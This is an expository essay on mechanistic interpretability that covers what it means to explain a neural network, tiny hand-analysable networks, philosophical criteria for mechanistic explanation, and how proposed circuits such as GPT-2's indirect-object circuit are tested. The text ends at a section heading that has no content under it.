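# What it means to understand a neural network mechanistically, and whether such understanding licenses prediction and control

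## What is missing when every weight of a network is known?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that studies the internal parts of neural networks to explain how they produce their outputs. A neural network is a program that turns input numbers into output numbers through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. These programs recognise images, play games and write text. The people who build one can read every number inside it, but in most cases they still cannot explain how it tells a cat from a dog. They also do not agree on what an explanation would look like. As *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) points out, the field has no shared formal definition of a "mechanistic description".

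### Weights, activations and layers

ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks that the Alignment Research Center released in January 2026, includes one small enough to follow on paper. It receives two numbers, one after the other, and has to point to the second-largest, which with two numbers simply means the smaller. It has two *neurons*, units that each hold one number, and ten *weights*, the fixed numbers by which it multiplies. ARC's researchers trained one version and built another by hand. In the handmade version every weight is 1 or −1. Both neurons, h₁ and h₂, start at 0, and each time a number x arrives the network updates them like this:

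new h₁ = ReLU(−h₁ + h₂ + x)

new h₂ = ReLU(h₁ − h₂ − x)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves all others unchanged. At the end, the first position gets the score h₁ − h₂, the second gets h₂ − h₁, and the network outputs the position with the higher score.

When the network receives 3 and then 1, its neurons hold 3 and 0 after the first number, then 0 and 2 after the second. The scores are −2 and 2, so the network picks the second position, where the 1 is. The values in the neurons are *activations*, the numbers a network computes internally while processing an input. Unlike weights, activations change from one input to the next. Larger networks arrange their neurons in *layers*, and each layer computes its activations from those of the layer before it.

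A little algebra gives a full account of this network. After the network reads the first number, a, the difference h₁ − h₂ always equals a. So after it reads the second number, b, the first neuron holds b − a if b is larger and zero otherwise, and the second holds a − b if a is larger and zero otherwise. This is true for every pair of numbers. An engineer can also see from this account that swapping the two output scores would make the network point to the larger number instead.

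Of the networks in the collection, the largest that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 weights, whereas large language models have billions. Another network, with 432 weights and 16 neurons, finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. The researchers worked out what five of its neurons do. One, for example, holds roughly the largest number seen before the latest one. ARC had no comparable account of the other eleven, most of which have denser connections.

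### Why its developers do not know how it works

Developers write code that fixes an ordinary network's layers and training procedure, and the training procedure then sets the weights. The procedure, usually *gradient descent*, starts from random weights. It then runs the network on examples, calculates whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would reduce the error, shifts all the weights a little in the directions that would, and repeats these steps many times. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) stress in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers only need to design this process, and almost never understand the mechanisms it produces.

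Training selects for low error, so the method a network learns may not be one a person would think of. One small network learned to add numbers as on a clock face, where 9 + 5 gives 2. It used a Fourier transform, which breaks quantities down into waves. Sharkey and colleagues recount that researchers understood this only in retrospect.

Lillicrap and Kording (2019) gave the classic statement of this problem in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* Fewer than 100 lines of code define an image-recognition network and its training, and students learn to understand that code in a course. Training then sets millions of weights. Although every weight and operation can be inspected, Lillicrap and Kording knew nobody who felt able to say how the network classifies an image as a cat.

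Researchers who know every weight of a network can compute any activation, repeat any experiment exactly and change any number inside the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare this access to that of a physicist who knew the fundamental particles and forces perfectly and could measure and move each atom at will. More data of this kind would not help researchers understand the network. They could even write out the whole network as a single enormous formula, but *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) argues that such a formula would be useless on its own for explaining what the network does in a specific context.

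Even a machine that can read long lists of numbers without tiring may not understand a network from its weights. Several groups tested this in November 2026, after researchers at MIT reported that GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, could look at the raw weights of a small network and name the game it had learned to play. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) confirmed the result and then tested Astra on networks trained on three new games. Astra reliably recovered the layout of the board, including all nine holes in a game of Whac-A-Mole, but mostly missed how the games work. In Whac-A-Mole, the player hits a mole by choosing the "do nothing" action, which Astra took for the action the player avoids.

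Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, got a similar result when Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 examined image-recognition networks of about 125,000 weights. Claude did accurate arithmetic on the first and last layers, then guessed what the results meant. One network sorted satellite photographs of land with 99.57% accuracy. Claude took it for an animal-picture classifier and labelled one output "frog", though the feature favouring that output responds most to trees.

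Goworek and colleagues had much more success with a network that Astra had written weight by weight to play Breakout. Only 815 of its 20,486 weights differ from zero. Two language models separately translated it back into a Python program, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. The comparison is uneven because here the models could analyse the weights with Python, and the project took three days, with few runs of each test. Still, the trained game networks were no larger than this one. The way training arranges the weights seems to be as much of an obstacle as their number.

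### Taking a network apart

*Reverse-engineering* a network means working back from its weights to a description of its method, as the two models did for Breakout. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, Bereska and Gavves (2024) set the goal as a complete specification of the computation, potentially as explicit as pseudocode, the half-formal notation programmers use to sketch a program. Sharkey and colleagues divide the work into three steps: breaking the network into parts, proposing what each part does and how the parts interact, and testing the proposals.

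Neurons are the right parts to study in the two-neuron network above, but they are misleading in large networks, where a single neuron may respond to pictures of both cats and cars. Researchers therefore look for *features*, which are properties of the input that the network's activations represent, either in one neuron or in a pattern across many. According to the *superposition* hypothesis, a network stores more features than it has neurons by overlapping them. Overlapping features seldom interfere with each other as long as most features are absent from most inputs. To separate the features, researchers train a second network, a *sparse autoencoder*, to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. A *circuit* is a subset of the network's components and connections that researchers credit with a particular behaviour, such as picking out the indirect object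 of a sentence.

Researchers test a network by interfering with it while it runs. *Ablation* removes a component's contribution, for example by replacing its activation with zero or an average. *Patching* replaces an activation with the one the network had on another input, to see what changes. For example, researchers might take an activation from a sentence about Rome, insert it while the network processes a sentence about Paris, and check whether the answer changes from France to Italy. A *steering vector* is a list of numbers that researchers add to or subtract from the activations to shift behaviour in a chosen direction.

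Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, point out that all of these intervention methods can show that a component matters to a behaviour, but the same effect may fit several accounts of what the component does. An unsuccessful intervention is also hard to interpret, because later parts of a network sometimes compensate for a part that researchers have removed.

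### Three criteria, and how they come apart

Physicists understand gases well without a complete low-level description. Nobody can usefully list the state of every atom in a gas, but an engineer can predict and control the gas using a few variables that summarize it, such as temperature and pressure. Lillicrap and Kording doubt that this example carries over to brains, because the atoms of a gas are interchangeable and each brain cell may be unique. Whether or not it carries over, the example combines three things that people want from an explanation of a network: a short description, prediction and control.

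One criterion for understanding a network is a *succinct description*, much shorter than the list of weights. Lillicrap and Kording hold that, so far at least, understanding requires this. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) suggests that a satisfying description is not guaranteed for every network, but that some description more compressed than a list of all weights and activity values should exist. Shortness can't be enough, however, because a zip file is shorter than the original but, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi remark, not obviously any easier to understand. The other two criteria are *precise prediction*, saying in advance what the network will output or how often it will go wrong, and *control*, the ability to change its behaviour in a chosen way. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding by these two: a person understands a network's decision-making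 if knowledge of its mechanisms lets them predict its behaviour or reach other practical goals, such as more precise control.

The handmade network with two neurons meets all three criteria, but a network can meet some of them without meeting the others. Suppose a network with two million weights sorts a company's email into ordinary mail and spam.

Anyone with the full list of two million weights can predict the network's verdict on a new message exactly, but only by doing every calculation the network does. The list alone doesn't show whether the network treats foreign names unfairly, or which weights to change if it does.

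The slogan "it catches messages that try to trick people" is easy to remember, but it isn't enough to predict whether a badly spelled invoice from a real supplier will get through. An engineer who wants more of those invoices to get through also can't learn from it what to adjust.

Finally, suppose an engineer adds random vectors to the activations of one layer until one of them stops the network from flagging invoices. The engineer can now let more invoices through by scaling the vector up, or fewer by scaling it down, without knowing why this works. The vector may act on the word "invoice", on attached files or on anything that sounds like a business, and in the last two cases some scams will also get through.

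*Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) describes a repair from the original MIT study to a network that steered a simulated car but kept driving it into a ramp and stalling. Astra changed 3.5% of the network's 171,664 weights in a single reply, and the car then succeeded in all 1,024 test runs. The edit clearly demonstrates control, but whether it also demonstrates understanding depends on how Astra arrived at it, which the test runs don't establish. Ahmed warns that an edit that improves a test score may come from search rather than understanding.

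### What it means to license a prediction

To *license* a prediction is to justify it for cases that nobody has tested. Running the network on a new input does not count, because that is the test. A description's past accuracy is not enough either, since it justifies some confidence only while new cases resemble the old ones. Ayonrinde and Jaburi contrast an explanation with an oracle, which gives answers without reasons. A listener can believe an oracle only on outside grounds, such as its record, whereas the content of an explanation gives reasons to believe it.

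In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small networks to accept or reject strings of brackets. Every acceptable string in the training data was properly nested, like "(())", and every unacceptable one had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, like "(()". Checking the nesting and simply counting the brackets therefore worked equally well on this data. All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar kinds of strings. The researchers then tested them on strings with equal numbers of each bracket but improper nesting, such as ")(". Some networks rejected these strings, consistent with the nesting rule, while others accepted them, consistent with the counting rule, and a few went by the first bracket alone.

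Suppose an observer watched one of the counting networks judge a thousand familiar strings and concluded that it checks nesting. The observer's predictions would be right almost every time, but they would fail on ")(". The observer could not have discovered the mistake from the record, because counting and checking nesting give the same answers on those thousand strings.

Evidence from inside the network can improve such predictions. Li and colleagues found that certain patterns of activation on familiar strings usually indicated which rule a network would follow on new ones. They based that prediction on a correlation across many similar networks, not on a worked-out mechanism. When they ablated the components behind these patterns, they found that some worked against the rule their patterns indicated.

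The weights of ARC's ten-weight network can give stronger grounds for a claim about its behavior than testing can. The trained version, unlike the handmade one, makes a mistake on about one in 13,000 random pairs. This rate can be measured by running tens of thousands of pairs and counting the mistakes, or it can be deduced from the weights. The gap between the two output scores always has the form a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where x₀ and x₁ are the inputs and a₀ and a₁ are positive numbers that depend on which of six regions of the input plane the pair falls in. In four regions, the sign of the gap is always correct. In the other two, a₀ and a₁ agree to within about 1 part in 2,048, so the network can go wrong only in a thin wedge where the two inputs are nearly equal. For inputs drawn from a standard bell curve, the wedge contains about 1 pair in 2π × 2,048, or roughly 13,000, which is very close to the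 measured rate.

ARC calls a figure reached this way a *mechanistic estimate*, which comes from the network's structure rather than from a sample of its outputs. It covers pairs that nobody has run, and the reasoning behind it shows where the mistakes will occur.

The same question arises for large models, with more at stake. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which records Anthropic's 2024 work on its model Claude 3 Sonnet, considers whether interpretability could reveal if a model that appears safe in training will stay safe in use. It could do so only if the analysis still holds for inputs unlike those the researchers studied. Encouragingly, a sparse autoencoder trained only on activations from text also worked on activations from images, though the researchers called this observation very preliminary. Nobody can yet make deductions like the one for ten weights at that scale, or at far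 smaller ones. For the network with 432 weights, ARC wrote in January 2026 that even a mechanistic estimate that only matched random sampling, for the same amount of computation, would be "a major research breakthrough".

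## What makes an explanation of a network mechanistic?

### Parts, interventions and levels

Biologists explain how a heart pumps blood by describing its chambers, valves and muscles and how they work together. Philosophers of science call this a *mechanistic explanation*. Such an explanation describes the parts of a system, what each part does, and how their organisation produces a phenomenon. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to work published in 2000 by Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver, and to later work by Craver and by William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen. The paper argues that interpretability researchers seek the same kind of explanation.

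The account of ARC's handmade two-neuron network is an explanation of this kind, in which the neurons are the parts and the connections between them are the organisation. Craver also stresses that mechanisms nest inside one another. A brain cell's firing is one step in the working of a brain circuit, and a biologist can explain the firing itself by describing how channels open and close in the cell's membrane.

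James Woodward describes explanation in terms of changes rather than parts. On his view, to explain an outcome is to show how it would have been different if something else had been different. An engineer has part of such an explanation if she knows that swapping the two output scores would make ARC's network point to the larger number.

Describing a mechanism usually lets us answer what-if questions, but a model can also answer them without describing a mechanism. Chirimuuta (2020), in *Prediction Versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience*, considers neural networks that neuroscientists train to predict how a brain cell will respond to a picture. A scientist can use such a network to find out how the cell would have responded to a different picture, yet nothing in the network represents the eye, the nerve or the cell. The network therefore fails Craver and David Kaplan's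 condition that the parts of a mechanistic model must map onto parts of the real mechanism. Chirimuuta leaves open whether it meets Woodward's standard. It does if correct answers are enough, but not if the explainer has to state what depends on what. The stricter reading seems better here, because someone with a perfect copy of a network could answer every what-if question about its outputs by running the copy, without knowing how the network works.

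The vision scientist David Marr separated three levels for understanding a machine that processes information. The *computational* level covers what the machine computes and why. The *algorithmic* level covers the steps it follows and how it represents the quantities involved, and the *implementation* level covers how something physical carries out those steps. ARC's network finds the smaller of two numbers (computational) by tracking a difference and checking its sign (algorithmic), using ten weights and the arithmetic of a computer chip (implementation).

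Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that researchers already know essentially everything about the implementation level. Writing out every calculation from an input to its output formally proves that the input gives that output, but the proof isn't illuminating. According to Ayonrinde and Jaburi, interpretability researchers want an explanation at the two higher levels that is still detailed enough to turn into a working program.

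### Four conditions

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes interpretability as still "pre-paradigmatic", and researchers have not settled on any of these ideas as the meaning of "mechanistic". In the most explicit definition, Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose that an explanation of a neural network is mechanistic if it is *model-level*, *ontic*, *causal-mechanistic* and *falsifiable*.

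A model-level explanation is about the network itself, not the software around it. A language model only assigns probabilities to the possible next pieces of a text. A larger system picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, and it may also give the model tools or combine several models. Someone who reads a model's written reasoning to find out why it gave an answer is explaining the system. Ayonrinde and Jaburi admit that requiring explanations to be model-level reflects the field's history more than any principle. The requirement also has a drawback. Only systems act in the world, so a correct explanation of a model may not explain what a system of many interacting models does.

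An ontic explanation refers to things that really exist in the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi contrast it with an *epistemic* explanation, which may help people understand or predict something but uses idealisations that correspond to nothing real. For example, saying that the aether pushed a bottle and the bottle pushed a pen off the desk describes a chain of causes, but the explanation is not ontic because there is no aether. Their machine-learning example is *grokking*, in which a network that seems only to have memorised its training data abruptly starts to solve new cases. In 2023, Vikrant Varma and colleagues explained this by the greater "efficiency" of the circuit that solves new cases. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that this explanation is not ontic, because it depends on a measure that the researchers hypothesised.

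A causal-mechanistic explanation follows a chain of causes from beginning to end without gaps. "The cube is heavy because it is made of tungsten" refers to real atoms but leaves out the steps. The condition also excludes several familiar ways of explaining things:

- by correlation, as when a forecaster expects high ice cream sales because of a reported shark attack (hot weather probably lies behind both)
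- by purpose, as when someone says that the heart exists to pump blood
- by general law, as when someone says that a metal rod grew longer because all metals expand when heated, without mentioning that its atoms vibrate more and move apart

The activation patterns that Li and colleagues used to forecast which rule a bracket network would follow belong with the shark attacks.

Finally, a falsifiable explanation makes predictions that a test could prove wrong. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) takes this requirement from Karl Popper. Almost no experiment could disprove the claim that a neuron "helps with comparing numbers". The claim that it "holds the largest number seen before the latest one" is easier to test, because finding inputs for which it holds something else would disprove it.

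Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that work outside the definition, such as reading a model's written reasoning, may well be useful, but they want a different name for it. The definition determines only whether an explanation is mechanistic, not whether it is good. *Evaluating Explanations* judges quality by a list of virtues, including *fruitfulness*, the probability that an explanation assigns to data its author did not have when devising it. Because the definition doesn't require fruitfulness, an explanation can be mechanistic and still predict new cases poorly.

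### Matching the network step by step

An explanation can predict a network's outputs correctly and still misdescribe how the network computes them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is *behaviourally faithful* if it produces the same outputs as the network. It is *explanatorily faithful* over some set of inputs to the extent that the activations it implies at each layer also closely match the network's own.

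After ARC's handmade network reads two numbers, it keeps only their difference. If it reads 3 and then 1, its neurons hold 0 and 2, the same values as after 8 and then 6, so the original numbers can't be recovered. Someone who thought the network stored both numbers and then compared them would still predict the right output for every pair, but would be wrong about what the neurons hold. The correct explanation predicts the output and also the values in both neurons after each number. An engineer who wanted to add a third step that used the original numbers would need the correct explanation to know that they are no longer available.

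The definition leaves the researcher to choose how close a match has to be, by what measure, and on which inputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the standard for a match depends on the purpose, since someone who wants to guarantee a system's safety needs more precision than someone who wants to steer it roughly. The choice of inputs matters because an explanation that matches every layer on English text may not match on computer code, and the definition gives no reason to assume it will. Explanatory faithfulness doesn't by itself justify extending a prediction to new kinds of input, but it gives better grounds than matching outputs does, because checking every layer gives more chances to detect a wrong method.

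The definition rests on Ayonrinde and Jaburi's bold assumption that a trained network which performs well on new data already contains an explanation of its own behaviour, in the form of computations over its learned representations. They call the idealised version of this explanation the *ur-explanation*, and they think each network has only one. A researcher's task is to extract it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi allow that it may be dull, for instance if the network has memorised its answers or relies on a collection of faulty shortcuts.

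Williams and colleagues doubt that there is a single correct way to divide a network into parts. When researchers train sparse autoencoders with different settings, they get coarser or finer sets of features from the same network. They often treat this as a defect because they assume that one set must be the true one. Biologists don't assume this about organs, cells and molecules, and which level matters most to them depends on what they want to know. Williams and colleagues would likewise judge a division of a network by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose.

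This is convincing where the divisions are at different levels or one is a finer version of another, but it doesn't help with explanations that contradict each other at the same level. For example, whether ARC's network keeps both numbers doesn't depend on the researcher's purpose.

### Can anyone check that the parts are real?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that there may be no test for whether a feature is real in the sense their ontic condition requires. One of their two substitutes is a set of criteria from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for when a pattern of activations represents a property of the input. The pattern must carry information about the property, and the network must use that information, so that removing it harms performance. The pattern must also be able to misrepresent, so that patching it into an input that lacks the property can make the network treat that input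 as having it. Patching the activations for Rome into a sentence about Paris to get the answer "Italy" tests this last criterion.

Their other substitute is an argument that Hilary Putnam made famous in defence of science. Scientific theories accurately predict new phenomena, which would be a miracle if the theories were not at least roughly true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply this argument first to networks, which predict new data very well, so their representations probably correspond to something in the world. They then apply it to researchers' explanations of networks. If an explanation successfully predicts the activations at every layer, and those activations meet Harding's criteria, the explanation is probably close to the network's own.

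How much this proves depends on how demanding the predictions are. The bracket networks that only counted did almost perfectly on familiar strings, so that kind of success is easy to achieve. Predicting every layer under intervention is much harder to do by luck. But nineteenth-century physicists made striking and correct predictions about light with theories that relied on an ether, which does not exist. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also warn that the statistical tests researchers run may be far too weak to establish explanatory faithfulness. At best, the argument supports the claim that a network contains some explanation close to the researcher's, but gives no reason to think that there is only one.

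In practice, researchers check whether a part is real by intervening on it, which is also how they check causal claims. The ontic condition therefore adds only the requirement that they say where in the network each thing they mention can be found. This requirement is useful, but weaker than the word "real" suggests.

### Why study the whole organisation?

Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a practical reason to look for mechanisms. They argue that most research on explainable AI follows a divide-and-conquer strategy, with separate methods for separate situations. One method highlights the input features that most influenced a particular classification. Another identifies what would have had to be different for someone to get the decision they wanted from a computer. Kästner and Crook think these methods are useful but, however many are combined,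 can't explain how the system works as a whole, and that without such an explanation nobody can predict what it will do in a new situation. Testing can't replace that explanation, because there are usually too many possible inputs.

Kästner and Crook use the example of CLIP, a model that learned to match images with text from the internet. If someone stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. A method that highlights the label shows that it mattered, but not why. Researchers who studied CLIP's insides found neurons that respond both to pictures and to writing. Kästner and Crook say this finding makes the mistake easy to explain and predict. An engineer who knows about these neurons can expect written labels to cause mistakes, but would still need tests to find out how often.

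They take their model of good practice from Chris Olah and colleagues' study of InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. It follows steps that philosophers have described in the life sciences:

1. *Decomposition* breaks a behaviour into simpler functions. The researchers grouped the neurons in the first five layers into families, according to whether they responded to lines, curves, colour contrasts and so on.
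2. *Localisation* assigns each function to a part of the system. The researchers followed connections back from the neurons that detect curves to the input, and found that simple edge filters feed early lines, which feed lines and early curves, which feed curves.
3. *Recomposition* rebuilds the system from what the researchers think they know. One of them set the weights of a curve-detecting circuit by hand, and it responded to test images much as the original did.

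The researchers also considered the rival explanation that the neurons recognised a few particular curved objects. They ruled it out by showing, with artificial images, that the neurons responded to curves regardless of colour or fill.

The curve circuit contains about 50,000 weights, yet the researchers could describe what it does in a few sentences. This is good evidence that large networks are not too complicated for this sort of work. Kästner and Crook add that researchers don't need to examine every weight, because the same patterns often recur. They also conclude that such explanations let experts predict and control a system in new situations. The curve circuit is not enough to support that conclusion, because someone who understands how early layers detect curves still can't say whether InceptionV1 will recognise a particular photograph of a dog.

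Williams and colleagues agree that the field should learn from the philosophy of mechanisms, and want it to work with philosophers on other problems too. One is that researchers use "feature" both for part of a network's internal state, such as a direction in its activations, and for the property of the input that it represents. Philosophers call the first the *vehicle* and the second the *content*. Which contents a language model represents is a different question from which activations represent them.

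Research on lie detection provides the best evidence that such distinctions matter. In 2023, researchers trained *probes*, small classifiers that read information from activations, to tell true statements from false ones. Some described this as extracting the model's "internal belief". The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that the probes did not generalise well, and argued that information counts as a belief only if the model uses it. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark then built new datasets to address the poor generalisation, and intervened on the activations to test whether they affected the model's outputs in the right way. A question about the meaning of a word had led to a better experiment. Interpretability researchers might have designed it without philosophers, as Williams and colleagues partly grant, but they would have risked reinventing distinctions that philosophers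 drew long ago.

### Looking at training instead

Lillicrap and Kording propose that researchers study how a network learns rather than what it has learned. The network's architecture, the measure of error that training reduces and the rule for adjusting the weights can be described briefly, but the trained weights contain a great deal of knowledge about the world, much of which can't be. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player needs only three rules never to lose. Nobody has found anything similar for Go. Most of what people know about balloons is a list of facts, such as that they are made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns hold them.

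Lillicrap and Kording also argue that the recipe is more useful than the trained weights. An engineer who knows the recipe can change it to train networks for many other tasks, but can do little with the weights alone beyond the original task.

But a recipe doesn't reveal what a particular network has learned. Li and colleagues' bracket networks learned different rules from the same data, and someone deciding whether to trust one of them needs to know which rule it follows. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) already listed a network's learning rule, entire training history and every connection among the things researchers know, and still found it unclear what understanding the network would mean.

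Lillicrap and Kording are open to changing their minds. They would count it as success if people had a language in which they could write a powerful network for recognising images or playing Go without training it. The hand-set curve circuit is a small step in that direction. So is the network that GPT-6 Astra wrote weight by weight to play Breakout, though its author was a language model rather than a person, and Breakout is far simpler than Go.

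*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* sets out a more ambitious programme for studying training, called *learning mechanics*. The name comes from physics, because a network's weights move through the space of possible settings during training as an object moves under a force. The programme seeks mathematical laws for this movement and its results. Its supporters say that training is hard to understand because it is complex, not because its equations are unknown. They study simplified networks that they can solve exactly, limits such as infinitely wide layers, and empirical regularities such as *scaling laws*, which describe how a network's error falls as its size and training data grow.

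Despite its name, learning mechanics is mostly not mechanistic in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's sense. A scaling law resembles the law that metals expand when heated. It does justify predictions about untested cases, since developers can use it to estimate a network's error before training it. They can also tune settings on a small network and transfer them to a large one, which is a form of control. But these predictions are about averages, so a developer who knows that a network will be wrong 2% of the time can't tell from that which inputs it will get wrong.

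Supporters of learning mechanics compare it to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology, and expect each to help the other. Learning mechanics aims to describe large, realistic networks, and its supporters expect it to fail for many small or handcrafted ones. So far, only small or handcrafted networks have been given complete mechanistic explanations.

### Does better prediction cost understanding?

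All these accounts treat understanding and prediction as supporting each other. Chirimuuta argues that the two can diverge, and that in parts of neuroscience they already have. She uses a test of understanding that the philosopher Henk de Regt took from physics, by which a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can see roughly what follows from it without doing exact calculations.

One of her cases concerns devices that read signals from a person's motor cortex and move a robotic arm. A method from 1986 assumes that each brain cell has a preferred direction and adds these directions together, giving more weight to cells that fire more. Anyone can work out without a computer that if the "down" cell fires strongly and the "left" cell moderately, the arm will move down and slightly to the left. The method also assumes, falsely, that the preferred directions are evenly spread. Neural networks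 trained on recordings don't make this assumption and control the arm faster and more accurately, but their users can't say in advance how a change in firing will change the movement.

In vision research, too, early models treated a cell as adding up the light falling on different parts of its field of view. These models work for dots and bars but not for natural scenes. A network trained on cells' responses to 25 minutes of moving images predicts their responses to new images well. Even when trained only on random flicker, it predicts responses to natural scenes fairly well.

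Chirimuuta doesn't think better interpretability would remove the trade-off. Even if someone recovered the exact equation such a network computes, it would be nonlinear and have many more terms than the old models, so scientists still couldn't see its consequences at a glance. She limits the claim to complicated systems that scientists want to predict outside the laboratory, and accepts that elsewhere a single model can be both accurate and intelligible.

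From this she concludes that understanding does not require truth. People understand a complicated system by simplifying and distorting it, and the old models of the brain helped them understand it even though the models were false. This is hard to reconcile with the ontic condition, which would exclude such models from mechanistic explanation because of their distortions. She also rejects a proposal by some neuroscientists to redefine understanding as the ability to predict and control. On that definition, the new networks would count as providing an understanding of the brain, and nobody could ask what understanding had been lost.

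Crook and Kästner reply in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman* that Chirimuuta confuses understanding a model with using a model to understand something else. They imagine a system whose behaviour depends on five factors. Bob predicts it by adding two numbers. He understands his model perfectly, but his predictions are poor. Alice's model has five numbers, each of which she should multiply by a different amount, but she sometimes mixes up the multipliers and always leaves out the fifth number. Her predictions are still better than Bob's, so Crook and Kästner say that she understands the system better, although she understands her model less well than he understands his.

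The example shows that a simple model isn't always the best route to understanding. It doesn't quite refute Chirimuuta, because Crook and Kästner already count rough prediction as part of understanding, along with answering questions and controlling the system. Someone who shares Chirimuuta's view could say that Alice is only the better forecaster. The example doesn't establish whether she can also explain *why* the system behaves as it does.

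The dispute changes when researchers want to understand the neural network itself rather than use it to study the brain. Their explanation then takes the model's place, and it can sometimes be both intelligible and accurate, like ARC's account of its ten-weight network. ARC is closer to Alice's position with its 432-weight network, where it has explained five of the sixteen neurons. But Alice predicts well because the number she leaves out happens not to matter much, and nobody has shown that the same is true of the other eleven neurons.

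## How is a proposed circuit tested against the network?

Researchers usually test a circuit by ablating every component outside it, running the circuit on a set of inputs, and comparing its outputs with those of the whole network.

### Counting disagreements

The simplest score is the *circuit error*. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, define it as the share of inputs on which the circuit and the network give different outputs:

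circuit error = 1 − (inputs on which circuit and network agree ÷ inputs tested)

If the circuit and the network agree on 190 inputs out of 200, the circuit error is 0.05. The circuit is compared with the network's own output rather than the correct answer, so a good circuit also repeats the network's mistakes.

A high circuit error means the circuit lacks something essential. But a low error doesn't rule out unnecessary components, since the whole network, treated as a circuit, has an error of zero. The score also doesn't test claims about the components, and it covers only the inputs tested. For example, a circuit taken from one of Li and colleagues' bracket networks could have no error on familiar strings and still differ from the network on ")(".

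### The indirect-object circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) reports a circuit in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, and proposes stricter criteria for testing it. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary", the indirect object.

GPT-2 is a *transformer*, a type of network that processes text as a row of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Its *attention heads* copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and its *MLP layers* process the information at each token separately. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output, patching one path through the network at a time to see which heads affected the answer. They ended up with 26 heads in seven groups, three of which do most of the work:

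1. *Duplicate token heads* detect that "John" occurs twice.
2. *S-inhibition heads* (S stands for "subject") steer the next group away from "John".
3. *Name mover heads* attend to the name that is left, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

Two more groups, the previous token heads and induction heads, detect the repetition in another way. Negative name movers make the right answer less likely, and backup name movers take over if researchers ablate the ordinary ones.

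To score the circuit, Wang and colleagues used the gap between the model's scores for the two names, averaged over many sentences. Call this gap F. For the whole model M it is 3.56, and the model prefers the right name 99.3% of the time. C is the circuit, and C∖K is the circuit after researchers ablate a set of heads K as well. The three criteria are:

- *Faithfulness*: |F(M) − F(C)| should be small.
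- *Completeness*: |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small for every set K of heads in the circuit.
- *Minimality*: for every head v in the circuit, there should be some set K of other heads for which |F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)| is large.

The first criterion is a kind of behavioural faithfulness. The other two, completeness and minimality, are easiest to see in a network that contains two copies of the same mechanism, either of which can produce the answer. A circuit with one copy is faithful. But if researchers remove that copy from both the circuit and the network, the circuit stops working and the network doesn't, so the circuit is incomplete. If the circuit contains both copies, removing a head from the first makes no difference while the second still works, so the head looks unnecessary. Its effect shows only after researchers remove the second copy, which is why the minimality test lets them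 choose K, the set of components to remove first.

The circuit did well on faithfulness, keeping 87% of the model's performance, a gap of 0.46. Every head also passed the minimality test, though for some the effect was only about 1% of the original score. The circuit did worse on completeness. There are too many sets of heads to test them all. Random sets and whole groups gave small mismatches, but when the researchers searched for the worst set by adding one head at a time, they found mismatches of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the behaviour they were explaining.

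A simpler circuit, without the backup and negative heads, had a faithfulness gap of only 0.1. It was therefore the better circuit by faithfulness alone, even though it left out heads that the model uses. Testing with random sets was enough to show that it was incomplete.

These criteria all compare final scores, so they don't test the descriptions of the heads. Wang and colleagues tested those separately. For instance, they checked that the name movers copy names in general, not only in these sentences. They also predicted that if the model relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. When they added a sentence that mentioned Mary again, the model gave the wrong name the higher score 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4%. This is good evidence for the role of repetition, but Wang and colleagues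 concede that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit, and that they don't fully understand how the errors arise.

The circuit also leaves a large part of the model unexplained. The researchers never ablated the MLP layers when they tested it, and the model can't do the task if all the MLP layers after the first are missing.

Later tests have found problems with circuits of this kind. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* reports that removing 20% of the connections in two published circuits had little effect, so the circuits were not minimal. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports on circuits that an automated method found for the indirect-object task. Their faithfulness scores varied with the wording of the sentences and were often below zero.

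### What to put in place of the missing parts

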